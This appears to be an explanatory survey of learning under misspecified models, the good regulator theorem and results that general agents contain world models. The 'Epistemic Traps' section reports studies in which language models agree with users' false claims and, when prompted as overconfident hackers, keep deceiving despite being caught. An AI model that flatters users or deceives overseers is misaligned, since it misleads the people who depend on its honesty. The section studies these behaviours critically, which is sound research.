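Economists call the first situation a self-confirming equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Levine (1993) defined for games in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. Each player chooses the best strategy given his beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes. The players can therefore repeat the game indefinitely without seeing anything that contradicts their beliefs.

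The idea also applies to a single agent, such as the driver who saves 10 minutes by taking the lane if it is open and loses 15 if it is closed. Suppose the lane is in fact open on 90% of days. She assigns a probability of 0.25 to this and 0.75 to its being open on only 10% of days. Her probability that it is open today is therefore 0.3, so she expects to lose 7.5 minutes on average by taking it. She goes round every day, although taking the lane would save her 7.5 minutes on average.

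Her model includes the truth, so it isn't misspecified. She lacks evidence, and whether it is worth gathering depends on how often she makes the trip. If she tries the lane once and finds it open, her probability that it is usually open rises to 0.75, and using it from then on saves an expected 2.5 minutes a trip. Since she thinks there is only a 0.3 chance of finding it open, the experiment adds an expected 7.5 minutes to the current trip and saves an expected 0.75 minutes on each later one. It is worthwhile if she will make more than ten further trips. If she will make only three, no experiment is worthwhile, because even knowing for certain what kind of lane it is would save her less than 2 minutes a trip on average.

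Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior is an extreme case. An agent with this prior expects hell if it ever departs from its policy, so it never tests that belief.

### The best fit among wrong models

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended this idea to agents whose models exclude the truth. Let $q(y \mid a)$ be the true probability of result $y$ after action $a$, and let $\phi(y \mid a, h)$ be its probability according to hypothesis $h$. The agent's strategy $\sigma$ gives the probability $\sigma(a)$ with which it takes each action. The misfit of a hypothesis is its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, averaged over the actions that the agent takes:

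$$K(\sigma, h) = \sum_a \sigma(a) \sum_y q(y \mid a)\,\ln\frac{q(y \mid a)}{\phi(y \mid a, h)}.$$

For a single agent, a strategy is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some belief satisfies two conditions:

1. **Best fit given the actions.** The belief gives positive probability only to hypotheses with the smallest misfit $K(\sigma, h)$.
2. **Best action given the fit.** Every action that the agent takes has the highest expected reward according to that belief.

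The first condition comes from Berk's theorem about passive observers, but here the agent's behaviour determines the weights. An action the agent never takes has zero weight, so its results do not constrain what the agent believes about it. If the model contains the truth, the smallest misfit is zero and the equilibrium is self-confirming. If the model is misspecified, the smallest misfit can be above zero, in which case the agent is wrong even about the results it sees.

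One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples comes from a story that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told in 1973. An instructor praises or criticises a student, who then performs again. The student's performance varies randomly around a fixed average, and feedback has no effect, but the instructor believes that each performance equals the previous one plus the effect of her feedback and some luck. Since better performances usually follow poor ones and worse performances usually follow good ones, she concludes that criticism helps and praise does harm.

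This belief gives her a reason to criticise good performances too, and only the cost to her reputation deters her. If this cost is about 1.8 times the performance's distance from the average, then in equilibrium she criticises everything up to one standard deviation above average, which is 84% of performances. The student improves by an average of 0.29 standard deviations after criticism and declines by an average of 1.53 after praise, so her experience supports her policy.

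### The monopolist's two prices

Esponda and Pouzo also consider a monopolist who has no costs and can charge either 2 or 10. On average she sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, for revenue of 68 or 20, so she would do best by always charging 2.

She believes that average sales are $a - b \times \text{price}$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5. The only line that fits average sales at both prices has $a = 42$ and $b = 4$, which are both outside her ranges.

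If she always charges 2, the line with $a = 40$ and $b = 3$ fits her sales exactly. But it predicts 10 sales at the high price, for a revenue of 100, so she should switch. If she always charges 10, several lines fit exactly, including the one with $a = 37$ and $b = 3.5$. That line predicts a revenue of 60 at the low price and 20 at the high price, so she should switch back. The other lines that fit lead to the same choice.

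The only equilibrium is a mixture in which she charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36. The line that fits best then has $a = 40$ and $b = 10/3$:

| Price | Predicted sales | True average sales | Predicted revenue | True average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3 | 34 | 66.7 | 68 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 2 | 66.7 | 20 |

According to her model, both prices earn the same, so any mixture of them is optimal. She is wrong about sales at both prices, even though she charges each repeatedly.

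She can't detect the mistake from her total revenue. Her average revenue is $\tfrac{35}{36} \times 68 + \tfrac{1}{36} \times 20 = 66.7$, exactly what she expects, because at the best-fitting slope $b$ the errors in sales, weighted by price, cancel out. An error in sales multiplied by the price is an error in revenue, so the errors in revenue cancel out too. She earns 1.3 less per period than she would by always charging 2, a loss of about 2%.

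An agent with a wrong model may even make the best choice. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who faces a progressive tax and doesn't realise that the rate rises with income. Suppose the tax is a quarter of the square of her income, the burden of her effort, measured in income, is a quarter of the square of her effort, and her income equals her effort plus luck. Her best effort is then 1. If she believes the tax is a fixed share of income, she finds that she pays about a third on average, assumes that extra income is taxed at the same rate, and works a third too much. If she fits a straight line to tax against income and doesn't require it to start at zero, its slope matches the true average rate on extra income at her level of effort. She then chooses an effort of exactly 1, though she still believes that the rate on extra income is the same at every income.

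### When behaviour does not settle

The monopolist can produce the equilibrium mixture without choosing prices at random. Suppose that she always charges the price that looks more profitable, and ignore her prior and the random variation in sales. While she charges 2, her estimate of $b$ falls until 10 looks more profitable. She then charges 10, sells only 2 units, raises her estimate and goes back to charging 2. This cycle keeps repeating, and in the long run she charges 10 about once every 36 periods.

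An agent cycles between two actions when each produces evidence in favour of the other. Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, showed that no single price is a steady state in a special case of the monopolist's problem.

Esponda and Pouzo proved that if an agent's behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but their result doesn't guarantee convergence. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) proved that beliefs and actions do converge in certain models where the agent can adjust its action by any small amount and a single number summarises its beliefs. The monopolist can't make small adjustments because she can choose between only two prices.

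*Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) describes the equilibrium for problems in which the agent's state changes over time. How well the agent's model fits then depends on how often each combination of state and action occurs. For instance, a driver who avoids a district gets no evidence about the choices she would face there.

### Learning that makes things worse

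The monopolist's losses stay small, but an agent's choices can also get steadily worse as it learns. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) shows how this happens to an agent who overestimates his own ability. When his results are worse than he expects, he blames something outside himself. He adjusts his behaviour to fit this false belief, which worsens his results and makes him more pessimistic still.

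We can follow the process in a simple example. A manager's output is her skill plus her team's quality, minus a loss if she delegates too much or too little:

$$\text{output} = \text{skill} + \text{quality} - 0.1\,(\text{delegation} - \text{quality})^2.$$

The best level of delegation equals the team's quality. The agent's skill is 10, but she is certain that it is 12.4. The team's quality is 20, and at first she estimates it correctly. After each round, she changes her estimate to the quality that would explain her latest output, and she sets delegation in the next round equal to that estimate.

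| Round | Estimated quality, and delegation | Expected output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 32.4 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 18.0 | 30.4 | 29.6 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 29.7 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| In the long run | 16.0 | 28.4 | 28.4 |

She started with the right estimate and the best level of delegation, but moved away from both as she learned. Her forecasts improved in every round. By the end, she got exactly the output she expected and had no reason to change anything.

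Underconfidence does less damage than overconfidence. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* describes an underconfident agent's mislearning as self-limiting. If the manager thinks her skill is 7.6, her first results are better than she expects, so she overestimates the team and delegates too much. This lowers her output and brings it closer to what she expected. Her estimate of the team settles at 22, and she loses 0.4 of output. The overconfident manager, who misjudges her skill by the same amount, loses 1.6.

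### "Epistemic Traps"

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to language models in *Epistemic Traps*. They argue that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, can be optimal given a misspecified model of what users reward. They use Berk-Nash rationalizability, which is broader than equilibrium and also covers actions that persist as part of a cycle.

In their formal model, an agent can agree with a mistaken user or correct him, and it wants approval. Agreement really wins approval with probability $p_S$, and correction with probability $p_H$. The agent, however, believes that the two probabilities are $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, so it can't represent a user who usually approves of both. If it agrees in a share $\pi$ of cases, the value that fits best is

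$$\theta^* = \pi\,p_S + (1-\pi)(1-p_H),$$

and the agent prefers to agree whenever $\theta^*$ is above one half.

Suppose that agreeing wins approval 60% of the time and correcting wins it 80% of the time. An agent that always agrees sees 60% approval and sets $\theta$ to 0.6. It infers that correcting would win approval only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects sees 80% approval, infers that agreeing would win approval only 20% of the time, and keeps correcting.

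| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Agent with this model | Agent with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Corrects | Corrects |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Either can persist | Corrects |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Alternates | Corrects |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Agrees | Agrees |

An agent with a correct model is honest whenever honesty gets more approval than agreement, but one with the misspecified model is certain to become honest only if correction gets approval more than half the time and agreement less than half. Xu and colleagues explain invented facts in the same way, replacing agreement and correction with "fluent" and "true" answers.

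Their second model concerns deception. An honest action earns a reward of 10, while a deceptive one earns 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone catches the agent. Deception is worthwhile only if the risk of getting caught is below 0.45. Suppose the true risk is 0.9, but the agent can't believe in any risk above 0.1. Its belief settles at 0.1, the closest it can get to the true risk. It expects 80 from each deception, gets −80 on average and keeps deceiving. An agent that can only believe in risks above 0.45 never deceives. If an agent can believe in risks both above and below 0.45, honesty is an equilibrium, but the agent may be honest only because it has never tested a pessimistic belief.

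The researchers tested both models on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. They listed the ten most recent choices and their results in the prompt as evidence, without retraining the systems.

In the sycophancy experiment, a user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat. The language model had to choose "agree" or "correct" and maximise a satisfaction score of 0 or 1. The researchers tried 100 combinations of approval rates for the two answers, with ten runs of 50 steps for each. In all six systems, the typical rate of agreement at the end was close to zero when only correction usually scored well, while the systems agreed almost all the time when only agreement scored well. Results varied most between runs when both approval rates were high or both were low, and the systems switched answers most often when both were low.

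The theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence for the theory's explanation. The researchers assumed that training had given the systems the misspecified model and didn't measure what the systems believed. A simple rule with no model of users, which repeats an action after a good score and changes it after a bad one, would also switch most often when both actions usually score badly. In addition, the theory describes what happens after unlimited evidence, whereas these systems saw only ten results at a time.

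In the deception experiment, the researchers varied the true risk of getting caught from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and used prompts to create three kinds of agent. The overconfident agents deceived almost every time, even when they were certain to get caught, while the pessimistic agents almost never did, even when there was no risk. The agents with a wider range of beliefs deceived less as the risk rose, but often didn't stop completely when it was above 0.45.

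The prompts in this experiment set the agents' beliefs. The overconfident agent's prompt stated that the risk was below 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures", so the agent may have persisted only because it was following instructions. The prompts also cast the overconfident agent as a hacker and told the pessimistic one that "safety is your highest priority", so their goals, rather than their beliefs, could explain the difference in their behavior. The experiment shows that one can prompt language models to ignore evidence about risk, but it doesn't show that ordinary training gives them a restricted set of beliefs.

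Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems that cannot hold beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. For example, a component that estimates risk could have a fixed minimum estimate. Such a system's model might still be wrong, but its errors would make it more cautious.

### Whether exploring helps

The driver who avoids the lane can correct her mistake by trying it, because her model includes the truth. Song and Cai (2026) tested this remedy in *Ask the World Before Acting*, using agents that run on the language model GPT-4o mini. Each agent keeps a list of beliefs about a changing world, such as whether a tool is available or where an object is. It can use a step to make a probe, which reveals the true value of one item on the list but leaves fewer steps for its task.

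The EnvProbe method chooses what to check by adding four scores: how important the item is to the task, how closely it relates to the next action, how long ago the agent last checked it, and how uncertain the agent says it is. With EnvProbe, 43.1% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end of tasks with tools, compared with 31.3% when it checked at regular intervals. In tasks about places and objects, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%.

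These results are hard to interpret. In the tasks about places and objects, agents that never probed reached 38.7%, more than EnvProbe. In the tool tasks, by the paper's own count, none of EnvProbe's probes corrected a wrong belief. Song and Cai attribute this to limitations of the scorer. Better beliefs also didn't always help the agent finish its task. When the researchers removed the uncertainty score, the share of correct beliefs in the tool tasks rose to 48.8%, but the success rate fell from 20.5% to 8.2%.

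A simple proof in the paper shows why an agent shouldn't check only the beliefs it feels unsure about. Let $E$ be the set of its wrong beliefs and $C$ the set of wrong beliefs that it holds too confidently to check. The share of its errors that it can find is at most

$$1 - \frac{|C|}{|E|}.$$

If an agent has ten wrong beliefs and is confident of seven, it can discover at most three of its errors, because it doesn't check the beliefs it is confident of. The driver has this problem if she is almost certain that the lane is blocked, because she then sees no point in looking.

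Probing can only correct items on the agent's list. If a door locks at a certain hour and the list has no entry for the time, the agent can check the door repeatedly without learning the rule. Exploring may lead an agent with a misspecified model to better actions, but it can't give the agent a hypothesis that the model lacks.

The sycophantic agent illustrates both points. Suppose that users approve of agreement 60% of the time and correction 80% of the time, and that the agent corrects one user in ten as an experiment. It sees that correction wins more approval, but its best-fitting $\theta$ is still 0.56, so it continues to prefer agreement. It comes to prefer correction only if it corrects more than a quarter of users. It then switches to correction, the better action, but ends up believing that agreement wins approval 20% of the time, when the true figure is 60%.

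The overconfident manager gains nothing lasting from exploring. Suppose she has settled at a delegation level of 16 and tries 20 again. She expects an output of 26.8 and gets 30. The quality estimate that explains this result is 18, so she delegates at 18 in the next round and then drifts back towards 16. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, a laboratory study, found that letting biased people experiment was ineffective and sometimes counterproductive.

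The manager's trial produces evidence that her model is wrong. Her output implies a team quality of 18 when she delegates at 20 and 16 when she delegates at 16, although the team hasn't changed. A colleague who compared the two results could suspect that she has misjudged her own skill. She can't reach that conclusion by Bayes' rule, because she gave it a probability of zero from the start.

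## What success shows about an agent's model

The overconfident manager ends up with accurate forecasts, a false model and a poor result. Other agents succeed with false models. The driver with an old map arrives on time if the route avoids every altered street, and the worker who misunderstands a progressive tax can still choose exactly the right amount of effort. One success doesn't prove that an agent's model is correct, but an agent may need a correct model to succeed often enough, or at enough different things.

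### The good regulator theorem

The best-known claim of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that nothing can control a system well without modelling it.

Their setting has three variables. $S$ is what happens in the system, such as the weather around a house. $R$ is what the regulator does, such as switching the heating on. Together they determine the outcome $Z$, such as the temperature indoors. The regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

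$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z).$$

Entropy measures how widely the outcomes scatter, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose cold and mild days are equally common. With the heating off, the house is at 12 degrees on cold days and 20 on mild days. Turning the heating on raises the temperature by 8 degrees. A regulator that heats only on cold days keeps the house at 20 degrees every day, so the entropy is zero. Any other rule makes the temperature vary.

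The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator follows a function $h$ from states of the system to actions, so that $r = h(s)$. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that in the same weather, an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another.
2. We could then shift some probability between the two actions so that the total probabilities of the two outcomes become more unequal. This always lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal after all.
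3. In each kind of weather, all the actions of an optimal regulator must therefore lead to the same outcome. We can keep one of these actions and drop the others, which leaves a function from weather to actions.

In the theorem, "model" means only this function, which may be constant. If a well-insulated house stays at 20 degrees in any weather with the heating off, an optimal regulator can leave the heating off forever, and that regulator still counts as a model of the weather. Even a function that isn't constant only specifies what the regulator does in each kind of weather, so we couldn't use it to predict tomorrow's weather.

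The theorem also does not cover every good regulator. If the house has two equally effective heaters, a regulator that picks one at random on cold days is optimal, but its action is not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby accepted this and called such regulators "unnecessarily complex". Their measure of success is also odd, because a faulty boiler that heated the house to 40 degrees whatever the weather would achieve zero entropy, the best possible score.

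Conant and Ashby nevertheless concluded that engineers have to build models and that the brain must model its environment because it acts as a regulator for survival. John Wentworth wrote in the essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that he had perhaps never seen a mathematics paper with a more misleading title and summary. Later authors have tried to repair the result. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, for instance, covers a regulator with imperfect knowledge of its environment.

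### A thermostat with beliefs

In 2025, Virgo and colleagues proved a theorem that applies to all good regulators, at least when the machine and its environment are deterministic and change in discrete steps. They did so by redefining what it means to have a model, so that a machine has one if an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently with that model.

The observer first chooses a good set $G$, which contains every pair $(m, x)$ of a machine state and an environment state that counts as success. The pairs can express a goal for the surroundings, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 degrees, or a goal for the machine itself, such as an animal's own body temperature. The machine is a good regulator if there is a regulating set $R$ of such pairs that meets three conditions:

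- $R$ contains at least one pair.
- Every pair in $R$ is also in $G$.
- $R$ is forward-closed, which means that from any pair in $R$, the next step leads to another pair in $R$.

If the machine and the environment start in $R$, they stay in $G$ forever.

A thermostat might have two states, "on" and "off". The room warms by one degree per step while the heater is on and cools by one degree while it is off. A crude sensor reads "cold" at 20 degrees or below, "warm" at 23 or above, and "medium" in between. The thermostat switches on after "cold", switches off after "warm" and stays as it is after "medium". If it starts on at 20 degrees, it cycles through six pairs of state and temperature: on at 20, 21 and 22 degrees, then off at 23, 22 and 21. These pairs form a regulating set.

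The observer can now interpret each state of the thermostat as a belief, namely the set of environment states that $R$ pairs with it:

$$\psi(m) = \{\,x : (m,x) \in R\,\}.$$

"On" stands for the belief that the room is at 20, 21 or 22 degrees, and "off" for the belief that it is at 21, 22 or 23. To check the updates, we work out which temperatures remain possible after each reading and see whether the new belief includes them all.

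| Old state and belief | Reading | Temperatures still possible | New state and belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| On: 20, 21 or 22 | Medium | 21 or 22 | On: 20, 21 or 22 |
| On: 20, 21 or 22 | Warm | 23 | Off: 21, 22 or 23 |
| Off: 21, 22 or 23 | Medium | 21 or 22 | Off: 21, 22 or 23 |
| Off: 21, 22 or 23 | Cold | 20 | On: 20, 21 or 22 |

The interpretation is consistent under the relaxed standard that lets a machine lose information. A person who reasoned perfectly from the "warm" reading would know the room was at exactly 23 degrees, but the thermostat's state does not record this.

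The same construction works for any regulating set. Suppose that $(m,x)$ is in $R$, that the environment moves to $x'$ and produces an input, and that this input moves the machine to $m'$. Since $R$ is forward-closed, $(m',x')$ is also in $R$, so $x'$ belongs to the new belief $\psi(m')$, which is exactly what a consistent update requires. Conversely, consistent updates give a forward-closed set. A machine is therefore a good regulator of an environment if and only if an observer can interpret it as having that environment as its model, updating consistently, never believing that its goal has failed, and having at least one state that stands for a belief that isn't self-contradictory.

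The model in this interpretation is correct only because the observer put the true environment into it. The observer also chooses the regulating set. With the largest one for the same room and goal, "on" stands for any temperature from 19 to 24 and "off" for any from 20 to 25. The beliefs become vaguer, although the thermostat has not changed.

The environment doesn't have to be the one the machine is in. If the thermostat were connected to a pump, it could keep the water in a tank between two levels in the same way. So by the theorem, it has an interpretation with beliefs about a water tank, even while it hangs on a living-room wall.

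Failure can rule out an interpretation. Suppose an electrician wires the thermostat to a cooler by mistake, so that the room cools when the thermostat is on and warms when it is off. The temperature soon leaves the range from 19 to 25 degrees, wherever it starts. No regulating set exists, so there is no consistent interpretation with the correct model in which the thermostat always believes that the temperature is in range. The interpretation in which the thermostat controls a heater remains consistent, but its model is now false.

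Many researchers in artificial life have built agents that perform tasks with no apparent model, which seems to contradict Conant and Ashby. Virgo and colleagues reply that these agents do have models, but some are trivial, like the doorstop's. A detective who eliminates suspects as she finds clues is at the other extreme. Her beliefs depend on her evidence at every step, and she couldn't solve the case without those beliefs. Since good regulators include both doorstops and detectives, Virgo and colleagues reject the advice that a designer must always start by building a model.

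### How much one goal reveals

The thermostat only has to keep a temperature within a range, which is easier than getting the highest possible reward. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) works out how much the policy of an agent that gets the highest possible reward reveals about its environment.

Imagine an observer who knows that a world has $N$ states and $K$ actions but has no idea which actions lead where. She spreads her probability evenly over all possible sets of transition probabilities. She then learns which policy is optimal for a known reward. A policy without memory or randomness picks one action for each state, so there are $K^N$ policies. Harwood and colleagues proved that almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy, and that each policy is optimal in an equal share of the environments.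 The observer can therefore discard all but one part in $K^N$ of the possibilities, which gives her

$$\log_2 K^N = N \log_2 K \text{ bits of information.}$$

The shares are equal because we can swap the effects of two actions. If going left is optimal in some world, going right is optimal in the world where left and right have swapped effects. The result holds for any reward that depends only on the state and varies between states.

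In a world with 20 states and five actions, the observer learns roughly 46 bits. A full description of that world contains 1,900 independent probabilities, so she knows very little about it. An agent with a single purpose can do without most of that description, as we also saw with models that only get the values right.

### Recovering a model from many goals

An agent that can pursue many different goals reveals far more about its model. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that we can calculate the environment's transition probabilities from such an agent's policy. Their procedure finds the model from the policy and the goals, whereas planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and other methods infer a goal from a policy and a model.

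The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent observes the current state, receives its goal as an instruction, and doesn't act at random.
- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. Each sub-goal is a state or action that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
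- For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The number $\delta$ is its maximum failure rate.

One of the paper's examples is a maintenance robot that must either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. It has to weigh the chance that the repairs will work against the chance of finding the engineer.

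Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and let $\hat P$ be the estimate that we recover from the policy. The theorem states that, for $n > 1$,

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with a true probability of 0.3, the largest possible errors are:

| Depth of goals | Failure rate up to 0.1 | Failure rate up to 0.9 |
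|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

An agent's policy must contain accurate information about its environment even if the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, provided that it does so for long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If an event's true probability is 0.01, the error bound at depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.015. This is larger than the probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard.

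### Asking about a door

We can recover a probability by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot is testing a door that sticks, and each push opens it with probability 0.3. The robot must push the door ten times, returning to the same position before each push. We tell it to turn left or right first. After a left turn, it succeeds if the door opens at most $r$ times, and after a right turn, it succeeds if the door opens more than $r$ times. We repeat the instruction with different values of $r$ and record only which way the robot turns first.

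| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ openings | Chance of more than $r$ | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

An optimal robot switches from right to left at $r = 3$, which it would do only if the chance of opening were between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 pushes it would switch at 30, which narrows the range to 0.296 to 0.306. We can repeat this for every state, action and result until we have the whole model, without looking inside the robot.

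A less reliable robot gives a less precise answer. If its failure rate can be as high as 0.5, it may choose the worse alternative whenever that alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one, so it could switch at 2, 3 or 4. More pushes compensate for this imprecision, so the error bound falls as the goals get deeper.

This method avoids the problem that an observer can explain any behaviour by choosing a suitable goal. The experimenter sets the goals and can check how often the robot achieves them.

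Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes reveal much less. Suppose an agent has to light a lamp at the next step, and the left switch works more often than the right. It should press the left switch whether the switches' chances of working are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent is optimal for every immediate goal, its policy doesn't narrow down any single transition probability, which could still be anything from 0 to 1.

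Another experiment tested the procedure on agents that break the theorem's assumptions, in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and longer records produced more capable agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate was 4%. An agent's occasional failures therefore need not ruin the estimate, at least in a small world whose states the agent can see.

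### Information in a policy and beliefs in an agent

The theorem proves that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and situation would pass the same test. Richens and colleagues say they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

They also describe a version of the theorem for an agent's own model, which may be false. In this version, we assume that the agent has a model and that its policy is nearly optimal according to that model, rather than that the agent succeeds in the world. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model, with the same bound on the error.

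Suppose the robot believes each push opens the door with probability 0.6. It then switches from right to left at $r = 6$ instead of 3, and from this we can infer that it believes the probability is about 0.6. At $r = 5$ it turns right, which succeeds only if the door opens more than five times. The true chance of that is only 5%, while turning left would have succeeded 95% of the time, so the robot's failures show that its model is wrong even though its choices fit the model perfectly.

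So we can use the same questions to learn what a consistent agent believes and, from its success rate, whether those beliefs are accurate. If we asked the robot only about $r = 1$ or $r = 8$, its false belief would not lower its success rate, because the best turn is the same under both probabilities.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem excludes agents that choose at random and agents that can't observe the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both.

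For an agent that may act at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between left and right always achieves at least half of the best possible chance of success, even if it knows nothing about the door. To do better, it must favour the more likely alternative whenever the two probabilities differ enough. The error still falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, though the bound is looser. For 100 pushes of the door and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.07.

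Cifuentes also found simpler questions for agents that don't act at random. We can ask the robot to choose between having the door open on a single push and having it stay shut on several pushes in a row. The chance of opening on a single push is 0.3, while the chance of three failures in a row is 0.34 and the chance of four is 0.24. An optimal robot therefore prefers three failures to one opening, but one opening to four failures. From these two choices alone, we can infer that the chance of opening is between 0.276 and 0.318.

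The extension to hidden states surprisingly holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. If the robot can't see or feel the door, it can succeed without ever finding out that it has. There is no time limit, so if it moves at random, it will eventually push the door as often as the goal requires. The only decision that matters is the first turn, and to get that right the robot needs to know how likely the door is to open.

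This works because the experimenter states the goals in terms of the environment's actual states. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, and everything looked the same, an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. Likewise, the two-tally machine would never need to learn that its inputs come from Pólya's urn and not from a coin if its goals concerned only those inputs. Cifuentes leaves open how much of the environment we could recover from an agent with such goals, and notes that the theorem might also fail if the agent had to hurry.

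### Predicting the agent in a new environment

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that even if an agent's model is correct about the effects of everything it can do in one environment, we often can't predict what it would do in another. They call an agent "grounded" in an environment if its model gives the true probabilities of all results of each of its decisions there.

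In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease, treatment 0 and treatment 1. The patient's blood pressure also affects recovery. The system is grounded, so it knows that 40% of patients recover with treatment 0 and 60% with treatment 1. It also knows how recovery varies with blood pressure. Its developers now want to use it for patients who take a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure under control. We want to predict which treatment it will choose for them.

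Only 40% of the original patients had controlled blood pressure. The data contain nothing about how the other 60% would have responded to the treatments if someone had controlled theirs. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree on everything the system has observed but disagree about these patients:

| Recovery rate | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
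| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model would choose treatment 1, and a system with the second would choose treatment 0, even though their past behaviour could be identical. Each would act optimally according to its own model. Both models would have been correct about the system's own decisions in the old environment, but at least one would be wrong about the new environment.

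Past behaviour still limits how well each treatment could work with the second drug. Among the original patients, 20% had controlled blood pressure and recovered with treatment 0, and 40% did so with treatment 1. The second drug changes nothing for these patients, so when it is added, between 20% and 80% of all patients must recover with treatment 0, and between 40% and 100% with treatment 1. The advantage of treatment 1 could therefore be anything from −40 to +80 percentage points.

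We can rule out a decision only if another is better even in the least favourable case. Write $z$ for controlled blood pressure. In this simple setting, a grounded system will certainly not choose $d^*$ if some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(\text{recovery}, z) \;>\; P_{d^*}(\text{recovery}, z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z).$$

On the left side, we assume that $d$ fails for every patient whose blood pressure was not controlled before, and on the right side, that $d^*$ works for all of them. If 90% of the original patients had controlled blood pressure, and 75% of all patients had controlled blood pressure and recovered with treatment 1, against 20% with treatment 0, the left side would be 0.75 and the right side would be 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. We could then be sure that the system would not choose treatment 0. So an agent is more predictable when the new conditions were already common in the old environment.

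These limits assume that the system knows the old probabilities exactly and has no goals beyond what we measure. If its probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total, the range in the example widens to between −55 and +88 points. If we tell the system only that something about blood pressure has changed, we can't rule out either treatment.

Beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer. Bellot and colleagues asked whether a system believes that its decisions are fair, meaning that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group. They proved that any observed behaviour is compatible with the belief that group membership makes no difference, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that the system believes it is being unfair.

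### Success in more than one environment

The results on the sticking door and the second drug don't conflict. The robot's goals cover every action in its world, so its success shows that it is right about what those actions do. In the medical example, somebody else changes the patients' blood pressure, which the system could not do. If prescribing the second drug were one of the system's own actions, we could set it goals that depended on the drug's effects and find out what it believed about them.

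Bellot and colleagues proved that the limits also become tighter if the agent is grounded in several environments. For example, if the system had also learned the recovery rates in a trial where every patient took the second drug, we would know exactly which treatment it preferred for such patients.

Succeeding across environments can also require knowledge that an agent doesn't need to achieve many goals in one environment. Suppose that whenever a cook burns toast, smoke fills the kitchen and the alarm sounds in the same step. To achieve any goal in that kitchen, she only needs to know how likely smoke and noise are after each of her actions, not whether the smoke sets off the alarm or the alarm produces the smoke. But if someone removes the alarm's battery, she needs to know which causes the other to predict whether burning toast will still fill the kitchen with smoke.

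Richens and colleagues use the same kind of case to compare their theorem with Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem. According to the earlier theorem, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a model of causes and effects. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the old one.

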